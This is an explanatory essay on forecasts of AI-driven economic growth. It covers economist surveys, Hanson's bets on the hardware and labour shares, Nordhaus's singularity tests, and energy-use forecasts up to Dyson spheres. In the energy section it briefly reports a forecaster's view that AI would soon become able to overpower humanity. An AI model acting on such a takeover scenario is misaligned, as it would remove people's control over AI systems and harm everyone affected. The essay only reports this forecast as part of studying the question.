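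Even a tenfold increase in output would mean average growth of 8% a year over 30 years, or 26% a year over 10 years. A hundredfold increase over 30 years would mean 17% a year. So growth can be fast for a while despite a serious bottleneck, if everything else is automated quickly. People who predict explosive growth and people who emphasise weak links may disagree mostly about how many tasks machines will soon be able to do, and how easily people can move to the remaining tasks.

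### What economists expect if AI succeeds

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked people to forecast growth separately for different levels of AI capability. The study, by researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute, the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and several universities, ran from October 2025 to February 2026. Its final sample had 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took about eight hours to complete.

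Only about 3% of the 4,866 experts invited finished the survey. The economists who finished were younger and less cited than those invited, and only two came from the group of well-known economists that included Nobel laureates. Karger and colleagues reweighted the economists' answers by experience and continent, which made little difference.

They described what AI might be able to do by the end of 2030, and counted an ability only if AI had it as cheaply and reliably as people. Here are parts of each description, with the economists' answers about the US economy:

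| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance programming | Half of the jobs that take a person a day | Almost all jobs that take five days | Better than every freelance programmer |
| Robots | Unload dishwashers in some homes | Wash dishes as fast as people | Can help in any home or factory |
| Average probability | 39% | 47% | 14% |
| Median annual growth, 2025–2029 | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% |

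The growth figures in this table are easy to misread. The rapid scenario describes AI at the end of 2030, so growth from 2025 to 2029 would mostly happen before the AI was that good. Forecasts for 2045 to 2049 are much more revealing, because the economy would have had at least 14 years to adjust:

| Group | Overall median growth, 2045–2049 | Median in the rapid scenario | Typical 10th to 90th percentile, rapid |
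|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0% to 7.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3% to 9.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0% to 7.0% |
| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5% to 7.1% |

Even if AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, the median economist expects growth to be only about one percentage point higher in the late 2040s. The resulting rate would be below the 4.1% that the United States averaged from 1951 to 1973. No group's median is close to 30%, although a few experts forecast growth well above 10%.

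Suppose one person held the economists' typical views, giving the rapid scenario a 14% chance and growth above 7% a 10% chance within that scenario. She would then give the two together a 1.4% chance. Her overall estimate for such growth would be somewhat higher, because AI could reach the rapid scenario's capabilities after 2030, but she doesn't expect powerful AI to produce explosive growth by mid-century. An economist could accept the AI researchers' 2047 date for machines that outperform people at every task and still expect fairly ordinary American growth that year.

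The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the study, lists the economists' reasons. Many expected adoption to take decades, as with electricity and cars. Others mentioned ageing populations, trade wars, and the time it takes to build power plants, data centres and robot factories. Some thought AI could reduce GDP if it caused lots of people to stop working.

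Among the fifth of respondents with the highest growth forecasts, some expected scientific breakthroughs large enough to overcome all these obstacles. Others thought US GDP might no longer be a relevant measure. It isn't clear whether US GDP would include an economy in outer space, and a few respondents raised the possibility that the United States would no longer exist.

### Do they disagree about AI or about economics?

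Karger and colleagues also broke down the variation in economists' forecasts by source. For growth in 2030, about 16% of the variation came from disagreement about what would happen in a given scenario, and only 0.3% came from disagreement about which scenario would happen. Most of the rest was each economist's own uncertainty. Karger and colleagues conclude that economists disagree mainly about the effects of powerful AI, whereas Cunningham (2025) had argued that the disagreement is mostly about AI progress.

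This is partly a consequence of how little they expect AI to change growth. A quarter of the economists gave the rapid scenario a chance of 6.7% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. If rapid progress adds only one percentage point to growth, moving from 6.7% to 20% changes the average forecast by

$$(0.20 - 0.067) \times 1.0 \approx 0.13 \text{ percentage points}$$

If someone expected rapid progress to produce 30% growth instead of about 2%, the same disagreement about AI would change their forecast by nearly four percentage points. That disagreement therefore matters a great deal for people who expect explosive growth, but the sample contained few of them. The finding describes the economists in the sample well, but it doesn't show that arguments about AI capability are unimportant for everyone else.

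The scenarios may make the results harder to interpret, because two economists can agree that progress will be "rapid" while one imagines AI that barely qualifies and the other imagines something far more powerful. Karger and colleagues think this effect is small, because respondents' written explanations suggested that they understood the scenarios similarly. They also acknowledge that respondents may have relied too much on past growth, which the survey displayed prominently next to the questions.

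### Parity with professionals, and ordinary growth

The gap between AI capability and economic growth was already visible on a smaller scale. In September 2025, OpenAI published GDPval, a test of AI on work from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP. Experienced professionals supplied tasks from their own jobs, such as legal briefs, engineering designs and nursing care plans. Other professionals then compared an AI's work with a human expert's without knowing which was which.

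The best model at launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human expert in just under 48% of comparisons. By December 2025, OpenAI was reporting about 71% for GPT-5.2. Counting ties this way is generous, since a model that ties often can score above 50% while losing more comparisons than it wins. But a score of 71% means the experts won only about 29% of comparisons.

The US economy did not visibly accelerate. Karger and colleagues put average GDP growth for 2021 to 2025 at 2.4%, and growth in total factor productivity (output relative to the labour and capital used) at about 1%. In March 2026 they described the evidence on AI's economic effects as mixed. One study had found that employment of young workers fell in the occupations most exposed to AI, but a Danish study found a similar fall that was largely unrelated to which firms adopted AI.

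The tasks in GDPval come with clear instructions and the necessary files, and each produces a finished document or design. A professional also has to work out what the client wants, notice when the instructions are wrong and take responsibility for the result. OpenAI acknowledged that jobs involve more than tasks like these. A firm might also have to check everything the AI produced, which could take up much of the time the AI saved.

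The simplest explanation for the missing growth is that people weren't using AI for much of their work. Karger and colleagues report an estimate that generative AI assisted 3.35% of American work hours in 2024, and the economists' median forecast for 2030 was 10.1%. Suppose, for illustration, that AI saves people a fifth of their time in those hours. The increase would then raise output by about 1.4% over six years, or a little over 0.2 percentage points a year, which ordinary fluctuations in growth would easily hide. In the rapid scenario, the economists expected 24.2% in 2030, and the same calculation gives about 0.7 points a year. For growth to approach 30%, AI would have to do most of the work itself and expand production far beyond what today's workforce could manage.

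## Computing's share of the economy

AI could shift spending within an economy well before it makes total output grow faster. In 2014 the economist Robin Hanson used this idea to bet against people who expected software to take over many jobs soon. He bet that two official statistics, computer hardware's share of the US economy and workers' share of income, would not change much by 2025. Neither changed much, although AI improved enormously in the meantime.

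### What Hanson offered

Hanson (2014), in *AI Boom Bet Offers*, offered 20-to-1 odds that computer and electronics hardware would not rise above 5% of the US economy by 2025. Its share had fallen from 2.3% in 1997 to 1.56% in 2012. He was responding to people who said that this time automation really would destroy a lot of jobs, a warning he noted had come every few decades for centuries. If they were right, he reasoned, companies would want far more of the new software and would have to buy far more hardware to run it.

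At those odds, Hanson would lose $20 if the share passed 5% and win $1 if it didn't, so he would break even if the chance was 1 in 21, or 4.8%. One Twitter user took the bet for $50. Another offered 30 to 1 on the same bet, which breaks even at 3.2%.

The second bet was about labour's share of income, the part of output that goes to workers as pay. It had dropped from 64% to 58% in a decade. Hanson didn't think automation was the main cause. He thought the share might keep falling but was unlikely to go below 40% by 2025. Chris Hallquist took the bet, staking $100 against Hanson's $1,200.

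Both takers could reasonably accept their bets even if they expected to lose. Hallquist, for example, only needed to put his chance of winning above 1 in 13, or 7.7%. The bets therefore reveal less about what each side believed than the olympiad bet does, because both men in that bet published their probabilities.

### Both bets, checked

On 1 January 2025 Hanson added a note saying that he had won and that Hallquist was nowhere to be found. He evidently read "by 2025" as "before 2025 begins", but he also wins if it means "by the end of 2025".

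The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Gross Domestic Product* series for computer and electronics manufacturing gives $300 billion for 2024. That was about 1.0% of the US GDP of about $29 trillion, a lower share than when he made the bet. (The bureau has revised its data since 2014, and the revised share for 2012 is about 1.4%.) To pass 5% in 2025, the industry would have had to grow about fivefold in a year. Even in 2000, at the height of the dot-com boom, it was about 2.2% of GDP.

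Labour's share fell, but not nearly far enough for Hallquist. The Bureau of Labor Statistics first put it at 53.8% for the last quarter of 2025, the lowest since its series began in 1947. After revisions in autumn 2026, the index in the Bureau's *Nonfarm Business Sector* series implies about 54.1% for that quarter. The Bureau's *Productivity and Costs* (2026) then reported a new low of 53.0% for the third quarter of 2026. If the share kept falling as fast as it did over that last year, it would reach 40% in about 2041, though one year is a poor basis for a trend.

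Hanson was arguing against the claim that software would soon take many jobs, and by 2025 it hadn't. His opponents were also wrong about the hardware share, but that share was a poor test of the claim. For it to pass 5%, companies had to adopt the software, their spending on hardware had to grow much faster than the rest of the economy, and American factories had to make the hardware. Hanson's argument doesn't depend on the last condition, which comes from the statistic he chose.

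Suppose the chance of passing 5% was 10% if software took many jobs and 1% if it didn't (both numbers are invented). An observer who gave mass automation a 50% chance would then lower that only to about 48% after the miss. A hit would have raised it to 91%.

### A hundred times the computing, for a smaller share

A product's share of the economy is its price times the quantity sold, divided by total output:

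$$\text{share} = \frac{p \times q}{Y}$$

Take an economy that produces $10 trillion a year and spends $150 billion of it, or 1.5%, on computing. Ten years later it produces $15 trillion, and people buy a hundred times as much computing as before. Whether the share has gone up or down depends on what has happened to the price:

| Price of a unit of computing | Spending on computing | Share of the economy |
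|---|---|---|
| One-twentieth of the old price | $750 billion | 5.0% |
| One-hundredth | $150 billion | 1.0% |
| One two-hundredth | $75 billion | 0.5% |

In the bottom row, computing has become a hundred times as abundant, but its share has fallen by two-thirds. A forecaster who predicted the quantity exactly could still be wrong about the share.

According to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Chain-Type Quantity Index for Real GDP*, which counts a faster computer as more output, the quantity of computers and electronics that American manufacturers produced rose 13-fold between 1997 and 2024. Its dollar value rose only about 1.5-fold, so the price must have fallen by about 88%. Total US output in dollars more than tripled over the same years, so hardware's share fell by more than half.

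After Hanson made his bet, the share stayed low mainly because American factories weren't making much more hardware, not because computers got cheaper. Nearly all of that price fall came before 2012. From 2012 to 2024, the implied price fell by only about 6%, and the quantity rose by just 40%. From 2021 to 2024, as the AI boom was getting under way, the quantity fell by about 4%.

### Making computers and buying them

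Hanson's statistic measures value added, the value of an industry's output minus the cost of the materials and services it buys from other industries. If an American factory buys $60 of parts and sells a computer for $100, it adds $40. A company that buys the computer for its office records $100 of investment. So even if all the hardware came from American factories, investment in it could be much larger than the value added by its manufacturers.

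Much of the computing hardware that US companies buy is imported. When a company in Virginia buys a $30,000 processor from Taiwan, US investment and imports both rise by $30,000. GDP counts investment but subtracts imports, so the purchase adds nothing to GDP or to the output of American hardware makers. The processor affects GDP only later, through what the company does with it.

Ovide (2026), in *Economists debate AI's impact on US GDP growth*, reports that some economists credited AI investment with half or more of American growth in 2025, while others thought it had contributed very little. Much of the disagreement was about how to treat imported chips and equipment. The effect can look small once imports are subtracted. Final sales of computers added 0.01 percentage points to growth in 2025, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Contributions to percent change in real gross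 domestic product* series.

A hardware bet also leaves out what most users of AI pay for. A law firm that uses a chatbot pays a software company instead of buying servers. The software company may rent computing from a cloud company, and the income of both mostly counts as part of the information sector. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Value Added by Industry* series puts that sector at 5.4% to 5.6% of GDP in 2025, already above Hanson's threshold. But the sector also includes film studios, broadcasters, publishers and phone companies, so we learn little about AI from its passing 5%. A fair bet on the information sector would need a threshold well above the sector's share when the bet began.

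Hanson saw some of these problems. He wrote that it would be better to bet directly on software demand and to use worldwide figures, but that such statistics seemed hard to find.

### Would a bet on data centres have done better?

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta are the largest American buyers of AI hardware, and they publish what they spend. In February 2026, *AI race sends Big Tech's capital spending to stratospheric high* (Day and Bang, 2026) put their combined plans for the year at about $650 billion. After the next round of earnings reports, the Financial Times put planned spending at about $725 billion, up from about $410 billion spent in 2025. By November, the 2026 total looked likely to reach $740 billion, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which cites the Financial Times.

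Mint's *The AI spending boom is outrunning Wall Street estimates* (2026) adds Oracle to the four. Its figures for the first half of 2026 and analysts' estimates for the second half total $799 billion. For 2027, LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) reports a Bank of America estimate of up to $1,163 billion for the largest data-centre companies.

Here are those sums as shares of US GDP, which is taken as roughly $31 trillion in 2025, $32 trillion in 2026 and $34 trillion in 2027:

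| What the bet counts | Period | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Value added by US hardware makers | 2024 | 1.0% |
| Capital spending by the four companies | 2025 | 1.3% |
| Capital spending by the four companies | 2026, expected | 2.3% |
| The four companies and Oracle | 2026, expected | 2.5% |
| Largest data-centre companies, high estimate | 2027 | 3.4% |
| Value added by the US information sector | End of 2025 | 5.6% |

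Even the 2027 estimate falls well short of 5%, so Hanson would probably not have lost a bet on these companies' spending. With a lower threshold, the result can depend on the end date. A bet that the four companies would spend more than 2% of US GDP loses if it ends in 2025 and almost certainly wins if it ends in 2026. Someone could also have bet on the share's growth. Slides by Wachter and Wachter (2026) show five companies spending $155 billion in 2022, or about 0.6% of GDP, and a forecast of $755 billion for 2026, about four times that share. A bet made in 2022 that the share would triple by 2026 therefore looks likely to win.

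These ratios overstate the boom in two ways. The companies spend some of the money outside the United States, and $740 billion is only about 0.6% of world output, which is roughly $120 trillion. The money also pays for buildings, backup generators and cables, not just computers. But the figures leave out other buyers' hardware purchases. A more precise version of the bet would cover all purchases of computing equipment in one country, wherever it came from.

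It's unclear how much further the share can rise. *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026) reports that the four companies invested $496.7 billion in the first nine months of 2026, nearly as much as the $498 billion in cash their businesses generated. A year earlier, they had invested $257.4 billion out of $401.7 billion. To reach 5% of US GDP, they would have to more than double their spending again, which would require much higher revenue or a lot of borrowing.

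High investment is also weaker evidence than it looks, because companies build data centres for demand they *expect*. Wachter and Wachter use this spending to infer how large an AI boom companies anticipate. Day and Bang compare the build-out with the telecommunications bubble of the 1990s, when companies also spent heavily on new networks. A bet on high investment could therefore pay out even if AI disappointed.

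### Nordhaus's tests for a singularity

Hanson chose one ratio for each bet, while the Yale economist William Nordhaus worked out a set of statistics that should move if information technology were about to make growth explode. *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2015) defines the singularity as the point after which ever-faster improvements in computing and AI make economic growth accelerate sharply. Nordhaus dates it to when growth passes 20% a year.

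His main argument is that fast progress in computing isn't enough. What matters is how easily computing can replace everything else, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$. If computing becomes 1% cheaper relative to other things and people respond by using $\sigma$% more of it relative to those things, the ratio of spending on computing to spending on everything else grows at about

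$$(\sigma - 1)(h_1 - h_2)$$

where $h_1$ and $h_2$ are the rates of productivity growth in computing and in the rest of the economy. When $\sigma$ is above 1, computing takes a growing share and pulls the whole economy towards its own growth rate. When $\sigma$ is below 1, its share shrinks, and further progress in computing eventually hardly matters.

In Nordhaus's example, $\sigma = 1.25$ and the productivity gap is 10 percentage points a year. Computing's share then grows by about 2.5% a year, from 2.0% of spending to 2.6% in a decade, which he says is almost exactly what happened after 2000. At that pace, a share of 1.56% would take about 48 years to reach 5%. Hanson's threshold was therefore very demanding, even with computing's share growing steadily.

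Nordhaus found little sign of a singularity in consumer spending. Across dozens of categories going back to 1929, those that became relatively cheaper tended to lose a little of their share of spending, which slowed total growth by up to about 0.1 percentage points a year. But information equipment gained share even as it became about 21% cheaper each year, while video equipment lost share as it became 11% cheaper each year.

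He then modelled production with two inputs, labour and information capital (computers, software and similar assets). If capital can replace labour easily enough ($\sigma$ above 1 again), production depends increasingly on capital. Since people can use output to build more capital, growth accelerates. With a fixed labour force, capital improving by 10% a year and $\sigma = 1.25$, growth stays fairly ordinary for decades, then becomes extremely fast after about 70 years. It passes 20% a year at about the time capital's share of income passes 80%.

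The model predicts six changes, which Nordhaus checked in US data:

| Predicted change | Found in 2015? | What the data showed |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity grows faster | No | Growth drifted slightly down after 1949 |
| Capital takes a rising share of income | Yes | Up by almost half a point a year since 2000 |
| Capital goods get cheaper ever faster | No | The fall relative to wages slowed after 2000 |
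| Capital rises quickly relative to output | No | The ratio fell slightly |
| Information capital becomes a larger part of all capital | Yes | Software rose from 0.7% in 1990 to 1.6% in 2012 |
| Wages grow faster | No | Growth slowed after 2000 |

*Failed Singularity Model*, by Hanson, took this as a rejection of the model, since four of the six signs pointed the wrong way. Nordhaus also used the two positive tests to estimate how far away the singularity was. Capital's share would reach 80% in 2100, give or take 20 years, and information capital would need more than a century to dominate the capital stock. The published version, Nordhaus (2021), still concluded that the singularity was not near.

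Nordhaus considered the two share tests perhaps the most useful. They compare one sum of money with another, without anyone having to decide how much better this year's phone is than last year's. This is an advantage over GDP growth, which depends on getting such price adjustments right. But a share can rise for reasons unrelated to AI. Capital's share here is everything that workers don't receive as pay, including depreciation, mineral royalties and the income of small-business owners, and Nordhaus said that economists didn't understand why it was rising.

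Hallquist's bet used almost the same quantity as Nordhaus's threshold. If labour's share fell to 40%, capital's would rise to 60%, compared with the 80% in Nordhaus's threshold. Since 2017 labour's share has fallen by about 0.4 percentage points a year, close to the pace Nordhaus found. If that continues, capital's share will reach 80% in about 2110, so Nordhaus's date has hardly changed after a decade of AI progress.

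### The tests in 2026

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* now updates this kind of test every month, using 12 indicators for the United States. In July 2026 it rated two as strong evidence of a transformation, four as mild and six as neutral, and found no decisive evidence overall. The two strong indicators were capital's share of income and the share of businesses' fixed assets made up of software and research. Information equipment's share of all business equipment was mild evidence because it had only recently returned to its early-2000s level. Growth in output and productivity was neutral.

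The lab fits a trend to each indicator up to 2019, then simulates what would probably have happened if the indicator had stayed around its 2010 level. A result above 95% of the simulations counts as strong evidence, and one between 80% and 95% as mild. An indicator that has been rising steadily since before modern AI can therefore be rated strong without any recent acceleration. The lab says both of its strong indicators are continuing their historical upward trends.

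The lab also dropped one of Nordhaus's tests because the ratio of capital to output could rise or fall before a singularity. Nordhaus expected capital to grow much faster than output. The lab expects some kinds of capital to accumulate before automation raises output much, but thinks each machine would eventually produce more and more, which would make the ratio fall. His negative result on this test is therefore little evidence against a coming singularity.

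One of the lab's new indicators comes closer to measuring what Hanson's opponents were worried about. It is the share of each dollar spent on electronics that ends up paying for machines and other capital instead of workers, counted across the whole supply chain. At 100%, machines would be making more machines without any paid human work, which is roughly what Cotra means by self-sufficient AI. Because the indicator includes suppliers, moving a factory's work to an outside contractor shouldn't make the industry look more automated. As of July 2026, the share for electronics was flat or slightly falling.

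## A thousandfold rise in energy use, and the output of the sun

If machines ever make more machines without paid human work, energy use should eventually soar, because every mine, factory and computer needs power. In *AI Timelines*, from November 2023, Cotra, Kokotajlo and colleagues discussed when AI systems would be able to replace 99% of the jobs that people then did fully remotely, and when "humanity or its descendants" would use 1,000 times as much energy as they did then. The third forecaster, besides Cotra and Kokotajlo, was Ege Erdil, then at Epoch AI.

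The first is a capability milestone and the second an outcome milestone. Here are the median dates:

| | Remote jobs automatable | Energy use up 1,000 times | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 2027 (4 years away) | 2031 | 4 years |
| Cotra | 2036 (13 years) | no stated median | |
| Erdil | 2063 (40 years) | 2177 | 114 years |
| Gap between Kokotajlo and Erdil | 36 years | 146 years | |

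All three drew their forecasts as rough curves. The energy medians are the ones a reader, Vasco Grilo, later quoted to Kokotajlo, who did not dispute them.

### Where the extra 110 years come from

Kokotajlo's and Erdil's median forecasts differ by 36 years for AI doing remote work and by 146 years for the rise in energy use. Most of the second gap must come from what they expect to happen after AI can do the jobs. Each man's median lag between the two milestones can't be calculated from these medians alone, but both said enough for a rough check.

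Kokotajlo expected AGI around 2027, superintelligence within a year, and a self-replicating robot economy within about three years of that. When a commenter asked what would take so long, he explained that within a single year AI would probably become able to do all remote jobs, then to overpower humanity, then to do every other job. Replacing the workers would take longer. On this view, a surge in energy use would come too late to serve as a warning. He objects to using economic growth for the same reason.

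For Erdil, we can work out a lower bound. He gave a one-in-three chance that automating remote work would take more than 75 years, and a one-in-five chance that it would take more than 175. Interpolating between these, he gave it about a 77% chance of happening by 2177. His chance of the energy milestone by then was 50%, so

$$P(\text{jobs automatable by 2177, energy milestone later}) \ge 0.77 - 0.50 = 0.27$$

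His forecast date for a thousandfold rise in energy use is therefore late partly because he doubted that AI would master remote work this century. But he also thought there was at least a one-in-four chance that by 2177 AI would have mastered remote work and energy use would not have risen a thousandfold.

He didn't explain this in much detail. He distrusts arguments with wild conclusions, and said one could tell a compelling story for or against such a rise in energy use within 10 or 20 years. Kokotajlo thought that models and debates were better guides than a feeling that something sounds wild. He then suggested discussing the other question, and they spent nearly all of the three-hour conversation on it, although their largest disagreement was about energy use.

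In a later exchange about planning, Erdil said he usually responds to unexpected delays by multiplying a forecast, while Kokotajlo said he would add a few years. Kokotajlo argued that people underestimate delays when they imagine a series of steps, but not when they extrapolate a trend. This distinction is reasonable, but his energy forecast is a series of imagined steps, since robot economies have no trend to extrapolate. By his own rule, he should allow more for delays in that forecast than in his forecast for remote work.

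### Ten doublings

A thousandfold rise is almost exactly ten doublings ($2^{10} = 1{,}024$). The table compares the growth each forecast requires with past growth, using a commenter's figures for world energy use.

| | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, if growth is steady from 2023 to 2031 | 10 months | 137% |
| Kokotajlo, if it all comes in the last three years | 3.6 months | 900% |
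| Erdil, if growth is steady from 2023 to 2177 | 15 years | 4.6% |
| World, 1960–1978 | 17 years | 4.1% |
| World, 1978–2018 | 40 years | 1.8% |

Erdil's forecast is slower than Kokotajlo's, but it still requires energy use to grow for a century and a half slightly faster than it did during the boom of the 1960s and 1970s. At the pace of 1978 to 2018, the thousandfold rise would come after 2400. Energy Central's *AI, Fusion and the Limits of Growth* cites the physicist Thomas Murphy's estimate that American energy use has grown by 2.9% a year since 1650. Even at that rate, the rise would take until about 2265. Someone who expects AI to change little should therefore give a much later date than Erdil did.

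One commenter gave a thousandfold rise in energy use within 10 to 20 years less than a 0.1% chance. World energy use had taken a century to rise tenfold, and a large power station takes 5 to 10 years to build. Kokotajlo agreed that anything resembling today's industry couldn't grow that fast. His forecast depends on superintelligent AI designing an economy that grows much faster, so past growth is evidence against the forecast only if we doubt that such AI could design one.

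Forecasters can also estimate the lag directly, as nineteen people did for Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, what will be humanity's energy consumption?* (2024). In early 2025, their median was 425,000, about 2.4 times the present level, assuming the unit is terawatt-hours a year. They gave only a 0.4% chance to anything above 100 million, about 550 times the present level. Kokotajlo's median scenario falls in that range, but nineteen people is a small group.

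### Why a bet on 2027 failed

Grilo tried to bet Kokotajlo €10,000 on the energy forecast. He assumed a constant growth rate between 2023 and 2031, which would put energy use in 2027 at $\sqrt{1000} \approx 31.6$ times its 2023 level. Kokotajlo would win if actual use in 2027 was higher than that, and Grilo if it was lower.

Kokotajlo replied that his median for energy use in 2027 was the same as Grilo's. He expected nearly all of the growth to come after superintelligence. Suppose, for example, that energy use stays near normal until the end of 2028 and then rises tenfold every year. It would be 10 times today's level at the end of 2029, 100 times a year later and 1,000 times at the end of 2031. Only a bet on 2029 or later would test this forecast, and a bet on 2029 would test most of it.

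Grilo then offered to bet on superintelligence, as defined by a Metaculus question, arriving by the end of 2028. This time they disagreed about the event, but Kokotajlo objected that any winnings would come after AGI, when money would be worth much less to him. Yudkowsky had a similar problem with betting on economic growth, because he could win only when the world ended.

The usual solution is to pay the believer in advance. Kokotajlo considered taking $10,000 immediately and repaying $20,000 in 2028 if AGI had not arrived, but pointed out that a bank loan would be cheaper. Grilo calculated the interest and agreed. Kokotajlo had already made several bets of this kind, worth about $1,000 in total, and said he made them only to prove he was serious. His refusal to make another is therefore poor evidence that he doubted his forecast.

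### How fast could a power supply build itself?

Kokotajlo's date requires the energy supply to double every few months. Damon Binder, a physicist by training who works at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, estimates the physical limit in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4*. He starts with the *energy payback time*, which is how long a power system takes to produce as much energy as it took to build. If this time is $\tau$, the system's growth rate $g$ and doubling time $T$ are limited by

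$$g \le \frac{1}{\tau}, \qquad T \ge \tau \ln 2$$

A solar panel that takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 megajoules a day has an energy payback time of ten days. Panels like this couldn't double in number faster than about once a week, even if energy were the only limit on making them.

Today's large solar installations take about a year to generate as much energy as was used to build them. Most of the material in a panel helps it survive outdoors for decades, which is wasteful if the power supply doubles every few weeks. Binder therefore designs a panel to last one year. It is a thin plastic film that robots roll out over the ground and fasten with steel staples. Two layers of perovskite, a light-absorbing crystal, generate the electricity. The whole system, including iron-air batteries for the night and 1,000 kilometres of power lines, generates as much energy as was used to build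 it in 10.4 days.

This leaves out the factories. In a fast-growing economy most factories are new, so the energy that went into building them has to be spread over the few panels they have made so far. Binder's estimates imply a payback time of $10.4 + 154g$ days, where $g$ is the daily growth rate. At the fastest possible growth,

$$g = \frac{1}{10.4 + 154g} \approx 0.054 \text{ per day}$$

which means doubling every 13 days. Allowing for the time it takes to process materials and build the factories makes it 16 days. His other designs, with shorter power lines or no batteries, give between 9 and 23 days. If the factories needed as much equipment as today's do, the limit before allowing for these delays would be 32 days.

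These figures depend on very favourable assumptions, including that robots do all the work, factories sit close together, and materials arrive exactly when needed. Nobody yet makes the perovskite cells at scale. A catalyst in the batteries has to last a year, but researchers have so far run it for only hundreds of hours. Binder also had an AI model, Claude, estimate the size of the factories and how long they would take to build. He warns against taking the precise numbers too seriously, but thinks the general scale of days to weeks is fairly robust.

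The rest of the economy would probably limit growth long before solar panels did. Binder finds that if robots replaced workers and factories ran at full capacity, the economy could double about every 7 months with current technology. If it ran only on today's solar power, doubling would take about 17 months. Free energy would shorten the 7 months only to about 5.5, because machine tools and steel would then become the limit. He thinks steel and mining could speed up a lot, but that robots, vehicles and chips might be harder to speed up.

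A commenter on *AI Industrial Takeoff Part 1*, which opens Binder's series, also thought that chip factories might be the main bottleneck, but that they probably wouldn't prevent fast growth. Another commenter on the post pointed out that Binder calculates how fast an economy *designed* for growth could expand. Our economy would first have to build the right mix of factories, and his doubling times don't include the time that would take.

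Kokotajlo's 3.6 months is about half the 7 months that current technology allows, but several times longer than Binder's limit for the solar design. So Binder's work doesn't rule out Kokotajlo's date, but it suggests that superintelligent AI would have to improve most of heavy industry, and build the improved version, within a very short time.

Moorhouse (2026) interviewed Binder about the whole series in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* and gives its main result as the economy doubling roughly once a year, even under conservative assumptions and heavy regulation. The person who reposted the interview on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that Binder shows such growth is possible but says very little about how likely it is. The objection is right, because an upper limit on growth can rule out forecasts that exceed it, but people might build nothing like this even if they could.

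### The Earth is slightly too small

Binder's panels would produce about 6,000 terawatts if they covered all the world's land. That is about 333 times the present use of about 18 terawatts, or just over eight doublings. Covering the oceans as well, at the same output per square metre, would raise the total to about 1,100 times present use. A thousandfold rise from solar power would therefore require covering nearly the whole planet or collecting sunlight in space.

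Fusion or fission could supply the energy instead, but all of it would end up as heat. Spread evenly over the Earth's surface, 18,000 terawatts is about 35 watts per square metre. That is roughly nine times the extra heating from doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere.

Materials could run short earlier. According to Binder, known reserves of iodine and caesium would be enough for only about 100 terawatts, though seawater contains more iodine and other designs might avoid caesium. He thinks copper would become a problem only once panels covered most of the land. But copper seems likely to run short sooner, because the identified resources he lists would be enough for only about 1,700 terawatts, which would take panels covering less than a third of the land.

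The last two doublings therefore test something different from the first eight. A forecaster might expect industry to grow extremely fast on Earth but stop at a few hundred times today's energy use, because people want to keep their forests and farmland. She would have to give a late date for the thousandfold milestone, and we might mistake her for a sceptic about automation. A hundredfold threshold would have avoided most of this problem.

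### All the sun's energy

The sun produces about $3.8 \times 10^{26}$ watts, roughly 20 trillion times what people use. Human energy use would have to double about 44 times to reach that level. A Dyson sphere is a structure, or more plausibly a swarm of satellites, that would capture all of the sun's output.

| Doubling time | 1,000 times today's energy | The sun's whole output |
|---|---|---|
| 16 days (Binder's solar design) | 5 months | 1.9 years |
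| 3.6 months (Kokotajlo, late growth) | 3 years | 13 years |
| 7 months (current technology with robots) | 6 years | 27 years |
| 15 years (Erdil, steady growth) | 154 years | 680 years |
| 40 years (world, 1978–2018) | 400 years | 1,750 years |

The sun's output is 20 billion times larger than the thousandfold milestone, but at a constant doubling time it takes only about 4.4 times as long to reach. This is why people who expect very fast growth can talk about Dyson spheres and ordinary power stations in the same conversation. (The table assumes the same doubling time throughout, although building in space could be much slower or faster than building on Earth.)

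In the 2023 interview *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, Patel asked Christiano when there would be an AI *capable* of building a Dyson sphere. Christiano gave a 15% chance by 2030 and 40% by 2040, estimates that were already six to nine months old. He found the wording slightly odd, because building a Dyson sphere depends on a civilisation's physical infrastructure as well as on the AI. Later in the interview, he noticed that other probabilities he had just given implied about 60% by 2040, and he didn't know which figure he would endorse after more thought.

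His 40% is the chance that an AI capable of building a Dyson sphere will exist by 2040, not the chance that the sphere itself will. An AI might be able to design one and direct its construction decades before anyone finished it, and people might decide not to build it. "Capable" also leaves open how many factories the AI starts with and how long it may take. If it has a thousand years, an AI that could run an ordinary industrial economy might qualify.

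Christiano thought the Dyson sphere milestone might come about two years after AI that does human jobs. Finishing the sphere by then would require energy use to double every 16 or 17 days, about as fast as Binder's design could grow on Earth if nothing else held it back. Two years is much easier to believe as the time until AI is *able* to build the sphere. In the same interview, Christiano described the necessary growth as a factor of about a billion. Measured from today's energy use, the necessary growth is 14 doublings more than that.

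### Estimating one technology at a time

Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) argues that forecasters have thought much harder about how good AI might become than about how hard it is to build a Dyson sphere. Its example is Cotra's prediction that superhuman AI might develop near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology within a year or two. The prediction combines two claims. The first is that automated AI research would quickly produce AI far better than human experts, which Epoch AI finds quite plausible. The second is that enough of these AIs could then build almost anything within a couple of years, which Epoch AI thinks depends on the technology.

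It proposes that some researchers choose a technology and define it exactly, such as a probe that lands in another star system and builds copies of itself. They would then state their assumptions about AI, including how many AI workers there are, how fast they think and what machines they control, and estimate the time or resources those workers would need. Epoch AI knows of only one public example, Binder's work on energy.

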